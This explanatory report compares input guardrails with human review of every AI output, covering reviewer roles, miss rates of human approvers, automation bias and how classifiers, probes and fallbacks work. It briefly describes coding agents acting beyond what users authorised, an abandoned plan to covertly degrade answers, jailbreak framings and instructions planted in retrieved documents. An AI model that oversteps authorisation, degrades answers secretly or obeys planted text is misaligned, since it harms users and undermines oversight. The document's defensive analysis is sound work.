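# Input guardrails for AI systems that replace human review of every output

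## What does a human reviewer do, and what takes the reviewer's place?

An input guardrail automatically checks requests before an AI model answers them, and blocks or redirects those the model should not handle. Organisations use input guardrails with chatbots, policy assistants and drafting tools that run on large language models, which generate text in reply to text. An output guardrail checks the model's answer before it reaches the user. With these checks, an organisation can send users answers that no staff member has read.

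In per-output review, a person reads and approves each output before anyone uses or sends it. In the July 2024 survey behind McKinsey's *The state of AI*, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that employees reviewed everything it produced before use. A similar share said that people checked 20% of it or less. A guardrail replaces only part of what reviewers do, so an organisation that wants to move from full review to almost none needs to know what its reviewers were doing.

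### One question, with a reviewer and without

Citizens Advice is a network of charities in England and Wales that gives people one-to-one advice. Some of its local offices have used Caddy, an assistant that the British government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence developed with them. Suppose a client asks an adviser whether she will keep a benefit if her partner moves in. The adviser types the question into Caddy. According to Stanford Law School, Caddy searches only trusted sources, such as the government's website and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and drafts a response with links. The draft then goes to a supervisor. *Introducing Caddy* explains that the adviser sees the response only if the supervisor approves it, and otherwise sees the supervisor's comments. The adviser then talks to the client.

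The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Caddy* reports early results from a randomised trial. About 80% of the drafts were good enough to pass to advisers without revision, and supervisors had to correct or hold back the rest. Generating, validating and returning a draft took about four minutes in total.

*Carolina Guide* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about university policies without a human supervisor. When a student asks, for example, whether he can drop a course after the deadline, a component called the Orchestrator first compares the question with a list of prohibited query types. If it finds a match, the system immediately sends a fixed refusal without searching for an answer. Otherwise, the system retrieves the relevant policies and a model drafts a reply. An output guardrail then corrects minor rule violations in the draft and rejects drafts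 with major ones. A substantive answer must also include a minimum number of citations before it goes to the student.

People usually review outputs after the system has sent them, if at all. Carolina Guide logs all guardrail events so that staff can audit them. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, goes further and recommends sample review, in which people periodically read a representative sample of all outputs, including those that passed every automatic check.

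### The reviewer's five jobs

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) stress in *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article, that a regulator who asks for a human in an automated process might have many different roles in mind. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) combines several in one definition, which requires a responsible individual to confirm that the output is factually correct, appropriate for use, and "something they are willing to ...". This gives the reviewer three jobs: catching factual errors, judging whether the reply suits this person, and taking responsibility for it. The reviewer also stops misuse by refusing improper requests, and notices patterns. An input guardrail properly attempts only one of these five jobs, stopping misuse.

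Misuse means a request that the system should not serve, such as one for another customer's records or for help with a fraud. A reviewer who sees the request beside the draft can withhold the reply. An input guardrail can block the request before the system writes a draft. Catching misuse matters more for a public chatbot, which anyone can use, than for Caddy, whose users are the charity's own advisers and have little reason to attack it.

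An input guardrail cannot catch factual errors in an answer because it runs before the answer exists. Oregon tells reviewers of low-risk material to verify names, dates, amounts, policy references and conclusions, all of which are in the output. Improving the input guardrail does not help, because a legitimate question about a filing deadline can still get the wrong date.

Suitability is harder to judge. A reply may state the general rule correctly and still mislead a client whose circumstances fall under an exception. Caddy's adviser has spoken to the client and may know that the exception applies. A guardrail can crudely avoid the problem by blocking a whole subject, including suitable advice. *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses*, from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives investment advice as an example of a topic that an administrator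 might block. Without a ban, the filter has little information for judging suitability. *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, by Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, gives the example of inaccurate medical or financial guidance that sounds plausible and contains no forbidden word. All three work for Luminos.AI, a vendor in this market, and have an interest in concluding that guardrails need supplementing, but the example is sound.

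Taking responsibility is a different sort of job because it requires a personal commitment and involves no detection. Before release, an Oregon reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me." A filter can't make that commitment, so once the reviewer is gone, someone at the developer (the company that makes the model) or the deployer (the organisation that puts it to use) has to take responsibility.

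Noticing patterns is the part of a reviewer's job that organisations most easily forget. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who overrides a diagnostic system's mistakes and reports recurring ones to colleagues with wider powers. A clinical safety officer can then examine the trend, and a clinical lead can suspend the system. Even without a formal procedure, a supervisor who reads fifty drafts in a day can notice the same outdated benefit rate in six of them. An input guardrail usually judges requests one at a time. It can keep a log, but somebody has to read it to find the patterns. Under the scheme in *Persona Guardrail* (2026), developers or security analysts periodically review the requests that the guardrail misjudged. They may find a legitimate new need, in which case the list of permitted requests should grow, or a new form of attack to block.

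### Degrees of review

There are several arrangements between a person reading every output and a person reading none, and the usual terms blur them. Writers on oversight describe a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop". *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a causal definition from the researchers Baum and Laux, in which a human in the loop is necessary for the process to produce any output, while a human on the loop stands outside the process but can prevent, change or override what it produces. Companies use the terms less carefully. Prove AI's *Four arrangements, one name*, a vendor's essay about banks, counts at least four arrangements called "human in the loop", and a person approves every item in only one of them.

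It is clearer to ask which outputs a person reads, and when. Four degrees cover most deployments:

- Approval of each output. Nothing goes out until a person accepts it, as with Caddy.
- Approval of flagged outputs. An automatic check scores every output, and those with a doubtful score wait for a person. The rest go straight out. Passing a case from the automatic system to a person in this way is called escalation.
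- Sample review. The system sends everything, and people later read a share of it.
- Review after complaints. People read an exchange only when somebody objects to it.

The largest step on this list is from reviewing flagged outputs to reviewing samples. A reviewer who approves flagged outputs can still stop a bad answer, but by the time someone reads last week's sample, the user has had the answer for a week, and the reviewer can only correct the system and perhaps contact the user. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of oversight that looks only at aggregate performance, which scales well but "sees individual harm late". Review after complaints also depends on users recognising wrong answers, which is difficult because most of them asked without knowing the right one.

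Flagging finds only the problems a check was designed to detect, while sampling can also find problems nobody anticipated. For this reason, *AI Assurance* recommends drawing samples regardless of the automatic score. But a small sample will probably miss a rare error, however serious. Oregon accepts sampling in place of full review for repetitive batches, such as scanned pages being converted into text.

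Prove AI proposes a "coverage ratio", the share of items in a given period that a person actually reviewed, which would make these differences visible. The ratio is 1 when a person approves every output and 0.04 when people read one item in 25, though a company's documents may describe both arrangements in exactly the same way. The ratio can also fall without any decision to abandon review, as when someone changes the score at which outputs go to a person, so that fewer qualify, and the written policy stays the same. Nobody seems to report the ratio routinely, though doing so would take little effort.

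An organisation can use different degrees of human oversight for different work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching oversight to the stakes, so that a person approves each decision that is above a certain value or affects vulnerable people, and other decisions get lighter monitoring. *Security, Limits, and Responsible Use*, a course at Aalto University, makes a similar division by task. A model may format text or summarise logs unsupervised, but a person should check a drafted email before it is sent and explicitly approve changes to important records.

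### Why organisations stop reading everything

The plainest reason to replace human reviewers is volume. If a service sends 10,000 answers a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each, the reading takes 333 hours, which would require about 42 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. If traffic doubles, so does the number of reviewers needed, while automatic checks need only more computing power. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which draws on a survey of 628 organisations, concludes that the volume and speed of AI-written code make manual review increasingly ineffective. Still, 51% of respondents named the loss of human oversight among the top risks of AI.

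Delay matters most where the user is waiting. Four minutes is quick for an adviser who would otherwise research the answer by hand, but slow for someone waiting in a chat window. One of Carolina Guide's safety features added about 150 milliseconds, a delay its designers thought worth reporting. Review also costs money, since reviewers need training as well as time. AWS describes human review as the most time-consuming check and the one that gives the greatest confidence, and advises its customers to reserve it for the most critical responses. The money may buy less scrutiny than it seems to. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework, warns that review tends to become mere sign-off when reviewers are overloaded or the text is fluent.

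A stronger argument is that per-output review defeats the purpose of the tool. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that general-purpose AI can deliver the automation it promises only to the extent that people relax their oversight. To properly check a system's analysis of a mass of material, an officer has to redo much of it. This seems right for long analytical work but is less convincing for short answers with links to their sources. A supervisor checked every draft Caddy produced, and DSIT reports that the process was still significantly faster than human research and typing. Whether review cancels out the time saved depends on how much faster it is to check an answer than to produce one.

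In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), almost all participants treated a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected supervision to become lighter. One participant, who spoke about the energy industry, wanted to start with people in the loop and "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. This plan is reasonable if the confidence comes from measured errors. A long run of approvals is weaker evidence, since the reviewer may be approving outputs without reading them.

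### Counting a guardrail's mistakes

An organisation that relies on an input guardrail needs a way to state how often it is wrong. Many guardrails score each request by how likely it is to break the rules, and stop requests that reach a threshold set by the deployer. The guardrail can make two kinds of mistake at any threshold. An invented example of 1,000 requests, of which 50 should be stopped and 950 are acceptable, shows both.

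| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be stopped | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 19 | 931 | 950 |

The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of unacceptable requests that the guardrail lets through, here 5 out of 50, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable requests that it wrongly stops, here 19 out of 950, or 2%. A vendor could instead divide the 5 misses by all 1,000 requests and truthfully advertise a figure of 0.5%, but a buyer would learn very little from it about how well the guardrail stops misuse.

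Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. If the deployer lowers it, so that less suspicious requests also trigger a stop, the guardrail might catch 48 of the 50 and wrongly stop 95 of the 950. The miss rate would then fall to 4% and the false positive rate would rise to 10%. Which setting is better depends on the harm a miss can do and on what happens to the people the guardrail turns away. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) presents a method for making this choice when the guardrail is itself a language model working from written instructions. The user sets a maximum rate of missed attacks, and the method looks for the instructions that let the most harmless requests through within that limit. The paper also acknowledges that an overall pass rate can hide unequal treatment, since a guardrail with a false positive rate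 of 2% may stop one group of users far more often than another.

Some of the 50 bad requests will be jailbreaks, attempts by a user to get a model to produce what its rules forbid. A user might ask for the forbidden instructions as a scene in a novel, or claim to be testing the system's security. The guardrails that AWS sells include a filter for "known prompt attacks", but people who attempt jailbreaks look for wordings that are not yet known. A miss rate measured on undisguised requests is therefore a poor guide to how many disguised ones the filter will miss.

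The table also doesn't show whether the model's answers were true. All 931 acceptable requests that got through count as successes for the guardrail, including any to which the model then gave a false answer.

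## How many errors does human review of every output catch?

Human reviewers also miss errors and flag correct outputs as wrong. An organisation that wants to replace its reviewers should compare the guardrail with the share of errors those reviewers catch, which may be far below 100%. Researchers can measure this share by planting errors in the outputs under review and counting how many the reviewers catch. In recent experiments of this kind, reviewers have missed most of the planted errors.

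### One dangerous command per session

The largest of these experiments tested people who approve computer commands. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, so the user reviews each output. In "auto mode", a classifier reads the user's messages and the proposed action, and blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or outside what the user authorised. Because the classifier checks actions rather than questions, its success is only weak evidence about input guardrails. The figures for the human reviewers are more relevant here because they bear on any system in which people approve one output after another.

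Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command. The classifier judged the same commands.

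| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%).

A cautious organisation that kept both checks would have stopped 943 commands, so human review would have added only 0.6 percentage points to the classifier's catch rate. The testers caught 13.6% of commands overall, but only 6 of the 116 that got past the classifier. At their overall rate, they would have caught about 16. Perhaps the commands that the classifier missed also looked the most ordinary to people.

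The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed level. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, so the lower figure may be closer to what an organisation gets from a reviewer later in the day.

It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a deleted database would not have hurt them, and an engineer looking after her own company's servers would presumably read more closely. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care. Each tester met only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether people become more alert after catching one. Anthropic, which makes the product that did better, also doesn't report how many harmless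 commands the testers and the classifier stopped, so their false alarm rates can't be compared. Still, these objections are not enough to reverse a result of 800 to 6, at least for reviewers who are clicking through prompts.

The classifier did worse in an earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Engineers collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user had authorised. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Some of the 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused permission, so an attentive person had caught those. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up some code hasn't agreed to let it overwrite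 the project's shared history.

Anthropic concluded at the time that auto mode was not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August, with much more favorable figures, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the experiment, which compared the classifier with typical reviewers and had no group that read every command carefully.

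### Approval in everyday use

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone is poor evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent that approves about 99% of the requests it receives, but denied 90.3% of the artificial cases of overreach in a safety test.

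Comparing two kinds of decision gives better evidence. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Users may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch. But it suggests that people who approve individual commands with little scrutiny will read and object when they have to decide about the whole task.

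Many users stop reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with AI agents and found that users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of them. In another 31, the prompts contained too little information for users to judge the request, however hard they tried. For example, a prompt to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

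Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the sessions where users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so those with riskier work may have preferred manual approval, and because a model graded the severity of the harm.

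Reviewers' attention may also fade over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Over 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the reviewers' earlier periods to 36.8% in their later ones. Reviewers left an average of 1.01 comments on specific lines per review in the first tenth of their experience and 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of code by human authors in the same projects declined over those months, so a general increase in leniency does not explain the rise.

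Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, and note that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But they didn't directly measure the quality of the agents' code, which may have improved. Better code would earn more approvals and need fewer comments, so this pattern doesn't show that reviewers became habituated. Studies that plant errors avoid this problem because the experimenter knows which outputs are bad.

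### Doctors and AI-written drafts

Doctors who check AI-written messages to patients are closer to the reviewers a guardrail might replace. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports on an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), who asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 drafts in a simulation. Four drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

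In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages, four of which contained errors. On average, a doctor missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. If one draft in 20 contained an error like these, reviewers with the same miss rate would still send about 33 faulty messages in every 1,000, compared with 50 without review.

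Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited a faulty draft without fixing the error. An organisation that treats edits as proof of careful review would have counted these reviews as careful. 90% of the doctors said they trusted the tool's performance.

Later studies suggest the same. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's newsletter, describes a September 2026 study of junior clinicians who read medical information written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They detected 15.8% of its hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), and 13% of the clinicians detected none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, so an organisation can't assume that its reviewers will automatically take more care with the cases that matter most. However,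 both this study and that of Biro and colleagues used simulated cases, and senior doctors might do better than junior ones.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports more favourable results from a randomised trial in a working children's emergency department. The doctors edited 48 of 58 AI-written discharge documents before signing them. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the model had added, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly. Assessors rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as seriously consequential, though the sample was small.

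The gap between 18 and 6 is probably due to how easy each kind of error is to notice. An invented symptom stands out to a doctor who has just seen the child, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation reads as naturally as the correct one. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a heart condition.

*Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026) found a similar split in AI-written recruitment documents. The human reviewer caught every invented identity but missed about half of the subtler errors. These were plausible new claims and dropped qualifiers, as when "helped to lead a team" becomes "led a team".

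Human review in that study removed most of the fabrications but still left at least one in most documents. The average number per document fell by 59%, from 6.88 to 2.82. The share of documents with at least one fabrication fell from 96.7% to 75%, and this is the measure that matters to an employer who needs a wholly accurate document. Instructing the model not to add anything worked better than the review, though half of the documents still contained a fabrication.

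Reviewers can introduce errors as well as miss them. In the hiring study, one of the two documents that were clean before review contained a fabrication afterward. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* mentions a study in which AI models and people extracted the same quality measures from hospital records. Where the two disagreed, the person was wrong in nearly half of the cases. Experiments with planted errors rarely count false positives, in which a reviewer "corrects" a true statement.

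### Tutors who changed a quarter of the messages

Reviewers also do work that a count of factual errors leaves out. In 2025, Google and the British education company Eedi tested LearnLM, an AI model for teaching, in maths lessons at five secondary schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that LearnLM drafted chat messages to pupils aged 13 to 15. Seventeen experienced tutors could approve, edit or replace each message before it went out. They were told to revise a message until they would be happy to send it as their own.

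The tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. The approval rate rises to 76.4% if it includes drafts in which they edited only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. The researchers report five factual errors and no harmful content, which suggests that the high approval rate was largely deserved. But the trial didn't measure how many errors the tutors missed. The researchers planted no errors, and they later checked only the messages that tutors had edited or rewritten, so the count would not include any false statements in the roughly 2,700 messages sent unchanged.

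Few of the tutors' edits corrected facts. The most common reason for an edit, at 44.3%, was pacing. LearnLM would keep asking pupils to explain their reasoning after they had found the answer and wanted to move on, and the tutor would step in before they lost patience. Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone, for example to greet a pupil the tutor had helped before.

Doctors make similar changes. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) studied nine eye doctors answering questions about cataract surgery and found that much of their editing adapted accurate but generic drafts to local practice and patients' expectations.

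These were edits for suitability. A guardrail that caught more factual errors than the tutors would still have let the badly timed questions through. An organisation can sort its reviewers' past edits by purpose, as Google and Eedi did, to estimate how much of this work they do. If most edits concern suitability, removing the reviewers will change the service even when the drafts are accurate.

### Automation bias

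Trained people approve errors that they have the knowledge to recognise largely because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts the clearest experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

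Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the machine's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experimenters chose the 30% error rate in the second set, and a real product that was wrong that often might soon lose its users' trust.

Part of the bias comes from how people learn to rely on a tool. Medical Economics (2026) discusses a pilot of AI-written clinical notes at the University of California, Davis, in which 94.7% of the notes were free of serious errors. A doctor there would read about 19 notes, on average, to find one serious error. Each time she finds nothing, she learns to see checking as a waste of time, and doctors in the pilot signed nearly 15% of the notes without editing them. Reviewers of a more accurate system get even less practice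 at finding errors, so they may catch a smaller share of them. Fewer errors can still reach users, because there are fewer to catch.

A heavy workload or time pressure makes the bias worse, according to AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality. Hospitals often bring in AI tools to relieve busy staff, who then have an incentive to check less because that saves them the most time.

A draft also gives reviewers an answer before they have formed their own. AHRQ warns of confirmation bias, in which clinicians check an output less carefully when it matches what they already suspect. Good prose may add to this effect. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot at NYU Langone Health in which junior doctors edited AI-written summaries of hospital stays less than summaries written by physicians. But the senior doctors who read the summaries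 next found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones.

Training seems to be a weak remedy for missed errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which gave one group sound advice and the other advice with deliberate errors. It reports scores of 90% for the first group and 76% for the second. Making a diagnosis with an adviser is a different task from approving drafts, but these physicians had been taught about AI's failings and many still followed its wrong advice.

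### When reviewers read carefully

Human review can work well. *For the record*, a literature review on clinical documentation, cites evidence that human editing reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The conditions were favourable because speech recognition tends to make errors that leave a visible trace, such as a word that makes no sense in its sentence, and somebody who knows what the speaker meant can repair them. Omissions are harder to find, according to the same paper, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-written note.

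People defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A Caddy supervisor with a link to the official benefit rules can check an answer more easily than a doctor who would have to read several studies to test one recommendation. For approval prompts, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends showing whether the user could undo the action, which would help reviewers decide where to focus.

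Asking people to make fewer decisions should also help, since Claude Code's users object to plans much more often than to single commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, recommends matching approval to the risk of each action, so that people would not have to review routine requests. It also found that developers who watch an agent work and interrupt when necessary review its approval requests less closely. They may be relying on watching the agent as a safeguard, so an organisation that counts watching and approval as separate checks would overestimate its protection.

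Reviewers look harder when they expect errors. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed clinicians and found that they verified about 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more verified less, and those who had already seen errors verified more, though the survey can't establish which came first. An experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* gives some support to the idea that expectations matter. After a classification task with AI advice, 93% of participants who had been told about the AI's errors reported noticing mistakes, compared with 81.6% of the others. But noticing some mistakes is easier than catching every one, and the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly.

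Careful review takes time. Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors and concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing the replies themselves (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth, 2026). Where that is true, an organisation would do better to drop the tool or limit it to messages that a doctor can check quickly.

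*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects several ways to keep reviewers alert. Managers can rotate people between tasks and make sure that nobody reviews outputs whose approval would benefit them. They can also plant known errors in ordinary work and record which ones the reviewers catch, provided that they intercept any missed errors before these reach a user. Planting errors measures how often an organisation's own staff miss its own kind of error, which is a much better baseline than a figure from coders or radiologists. If the organisation runs a proposed guardrail on the same planted cases, it can also draw up a table like Anthropic's and see which errors only its reviewers stop.

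## How does an input guardrail decide what to let through?

An input guardrail often combines several checks, from simple text matching to language models that read the whole request. Each kind of check makes different kinds of mistakes. The organisation also has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the guardrail acts, and what the user gets when it does.

Suppose a customer tells a bank's chatbot that a shop charged her card twice. She gives the 16-digit card number and also asks for the balance on her ex-husband's account. The bank wants to help with the double charge, keep the card number away from the model, and refuse to disclose the balance.

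### Pattern rules and topic routing

A pattern rule searches for text of a fixed form, such as 16 digits in a row for a card number, or a name, an @ sign and a domain for an email address. When the rule finds a card number, the guardrail can block the message, but it is better to replace the number with a placeholder and let the rest through. The search takes a tiny fraction of a second, and staff can predict exactly what it will match.

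However, a pattern rule ignores meaning. A rule that looks for card numbers also matches a 16-digit order number. Programmers can avoid most of these false positives by testing the checksum built into card numbers, which about nine in ten random numbers fail. Lists of forbidden words have the same weakness, so a rule against "kill" stops a customer who wants to kill a frozen app. No pattern will catch the question about the ex-husband, because every word in it is ordinary.

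A router sorts requests by topic or intent and sends each kind to a different place. One common method converts the request into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The router compares this embedding with those of sample questions for each topic and picks the topic with the closest match. This still takes little compute, and the bank can add a topic by writing more sample questions.

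The customer's message has two topics, though, so a router that picks "disputed charges" may send on the whole message, including the question about the ex-husband. Topic is also a poor guide to purpose, since a trainer warning staff about phishing emails and a fraudster writing one both ask about phishing. A topic filter is therefore more useful for deciding which requests need a closer check than for deciding which to let through. OpenAI uses one this way, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). A fast model checks whether each conversation is about biology, and a classifier that uses more compute examines only those that are.

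### Classifiers, written policies and probes

To build a safety classifier, a developer collects thousands of requests, labels each as acceptable or not, and trains a model, often a small language model, until its scores agree with the labels. A good classifier can recognise an attempt to access someone else's records even when nobody listed that wording in advance. It costs more to run than a router because a larger model has to process every request.

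Most of a classifier's mistakes come from gaps in its training examples. It may miss harmful requests in a language that the examples barely covered. It may also flag a nurse's question about lethal doses if nearly every example that mentioned lethal doses was malicious. When the organisation changes its rules, someone has to prepare new examples and retrain the classifier.

A general-purpose language model can apply a written policy without this training. The bank gives it the customer's message and the rules, including one against disclosing accounts the customer doesn't hold, and asks whether to let the message through. The model could allow the question about the double charge and reject the one about the balance. Staff can change a rule by editing a sentence. But the bank pays for an extra call to a language model on every request, and the customer waits for it to finish.

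Vague rules cause many of this method's errors. For example, a policy that forbids "financial advice" doesn't make clear whether the chatbot may tell a customer that another savings account pays more interest, so the model may treat two similar customers differently. The model also reads the user's words, so a manipulative user may be able to influence the verdict.

A probe doesn't read the text at all. It uses the internal calculations of the model that is going to answer. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it produces thousands of intermediate numbers called activations, which it normally discards. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

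p(harmful) = σ(w · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

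One odd word can briefly push a probe's score up, so the researchers trained theirs on averages over 16 tokens. The probe then stopped recorded jailbreak attempts almost as well as a separate small classifier, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. A probe also requires access to the model's activations. The developer and anyone who runs an open model on their own computers have this access, but a bank that sends its questions to a developer's service usually doesn't.

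### Documents that the system retrieves

Many assistants search for documents before they answer, and anything in those documents enters the model along with the user's question. Someone may have planted an instruction in a web page or an email, hoping that an AI system will obey it. The user has done nothing wrong, so a check on only the user's message will miss the planted instruction.

Retrieved documents can contain text that tries to direct an AI system rather than inform a reader. To catch it, the system can split each document into passages and run a classifier or a policy model on them before the answering model receives any. If the check finds such text, the system can remove the passage, drop the document or search again.

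Documents are much longer than questions, so screening them can cost more than all the checks on the user's message. A 30-word question may bring in 6,000 words of documents. False positives are also likely, because ordinary documents are full of instructions that a user may need, such as "Send the completed form to this address". An assistant that searches only trusted sources, such as Caddy, needs this check less than one that searches the open web. The screening also does not test whether a document is correct or up to date.

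### After a flag

Refusal is the simplest response to a flagged request and the worst one for a user who had a good reason to ask. A fixed reply, like the one the university assistant Carolina Guide sends to prohibited questions, can be more helpful. Staff write it in advance, so the model can't introduce an error, and they can include useful information. For example, a bank could answer every message about a stolen card with its emergency number. But everyone gets the same text, so a fixed reply suits only requests that staff can foresee.

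A clarifying question works well when the wording is ambiguous. An honest customer can answer "Is this account in your name?" in a few seconds. Such questions are a weak defence against someone willing to lie, so the guardrail should use them to find out what users mean, not whether they are honest.

Escalation lets staff handle circumstances that no rule anticipated, but it takes time. If a service receives 10,000 requests a day and escalates 1% of them, its staff must read 100 cases, which takes more than three hours at two minutes each. If bad requests are rare, most of those cases will be false alarms, and staff may become less alert over the day, as Claude Code's testers seemed to.

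The system can also answer a request but monitor it more closely. Anthropic classifies cybersecurity requests to determine whether its model Claude Fable 5 should allow, monitor or block them, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026).

Fable 5 also replaces many refusals with a fallback. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the system tells the user. Most people who ask a harmless question therefore still get a good answer, and a malicious user gets help only from a model that is weaker in the dangerous field.

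The fallback still reduces performance. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap is only a rough measure of the loss. The combined pass rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

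Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic originally planned to subtly worsen Fable 5's answers to people who seemed to be developing advanced language models, without telling them. After a day of protest, it switched to a visible fallback. This change was right because a user who knows about a block can rephrase the question or ask elsewhere, while one who unknowingly receives a degraded answer may rely on it. In an organisation that no longer reviews outputs, hidden degradation would introduce errors with no reviewers to catch them.

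### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold stops more bad requests and more good ones, as the invented example of 1,000 requests showed earlier. To choose between settings, an organisation can estimate what each kind of mistake costs:

expected cost = (misses × harm per miss) + (false positives × cost per block)

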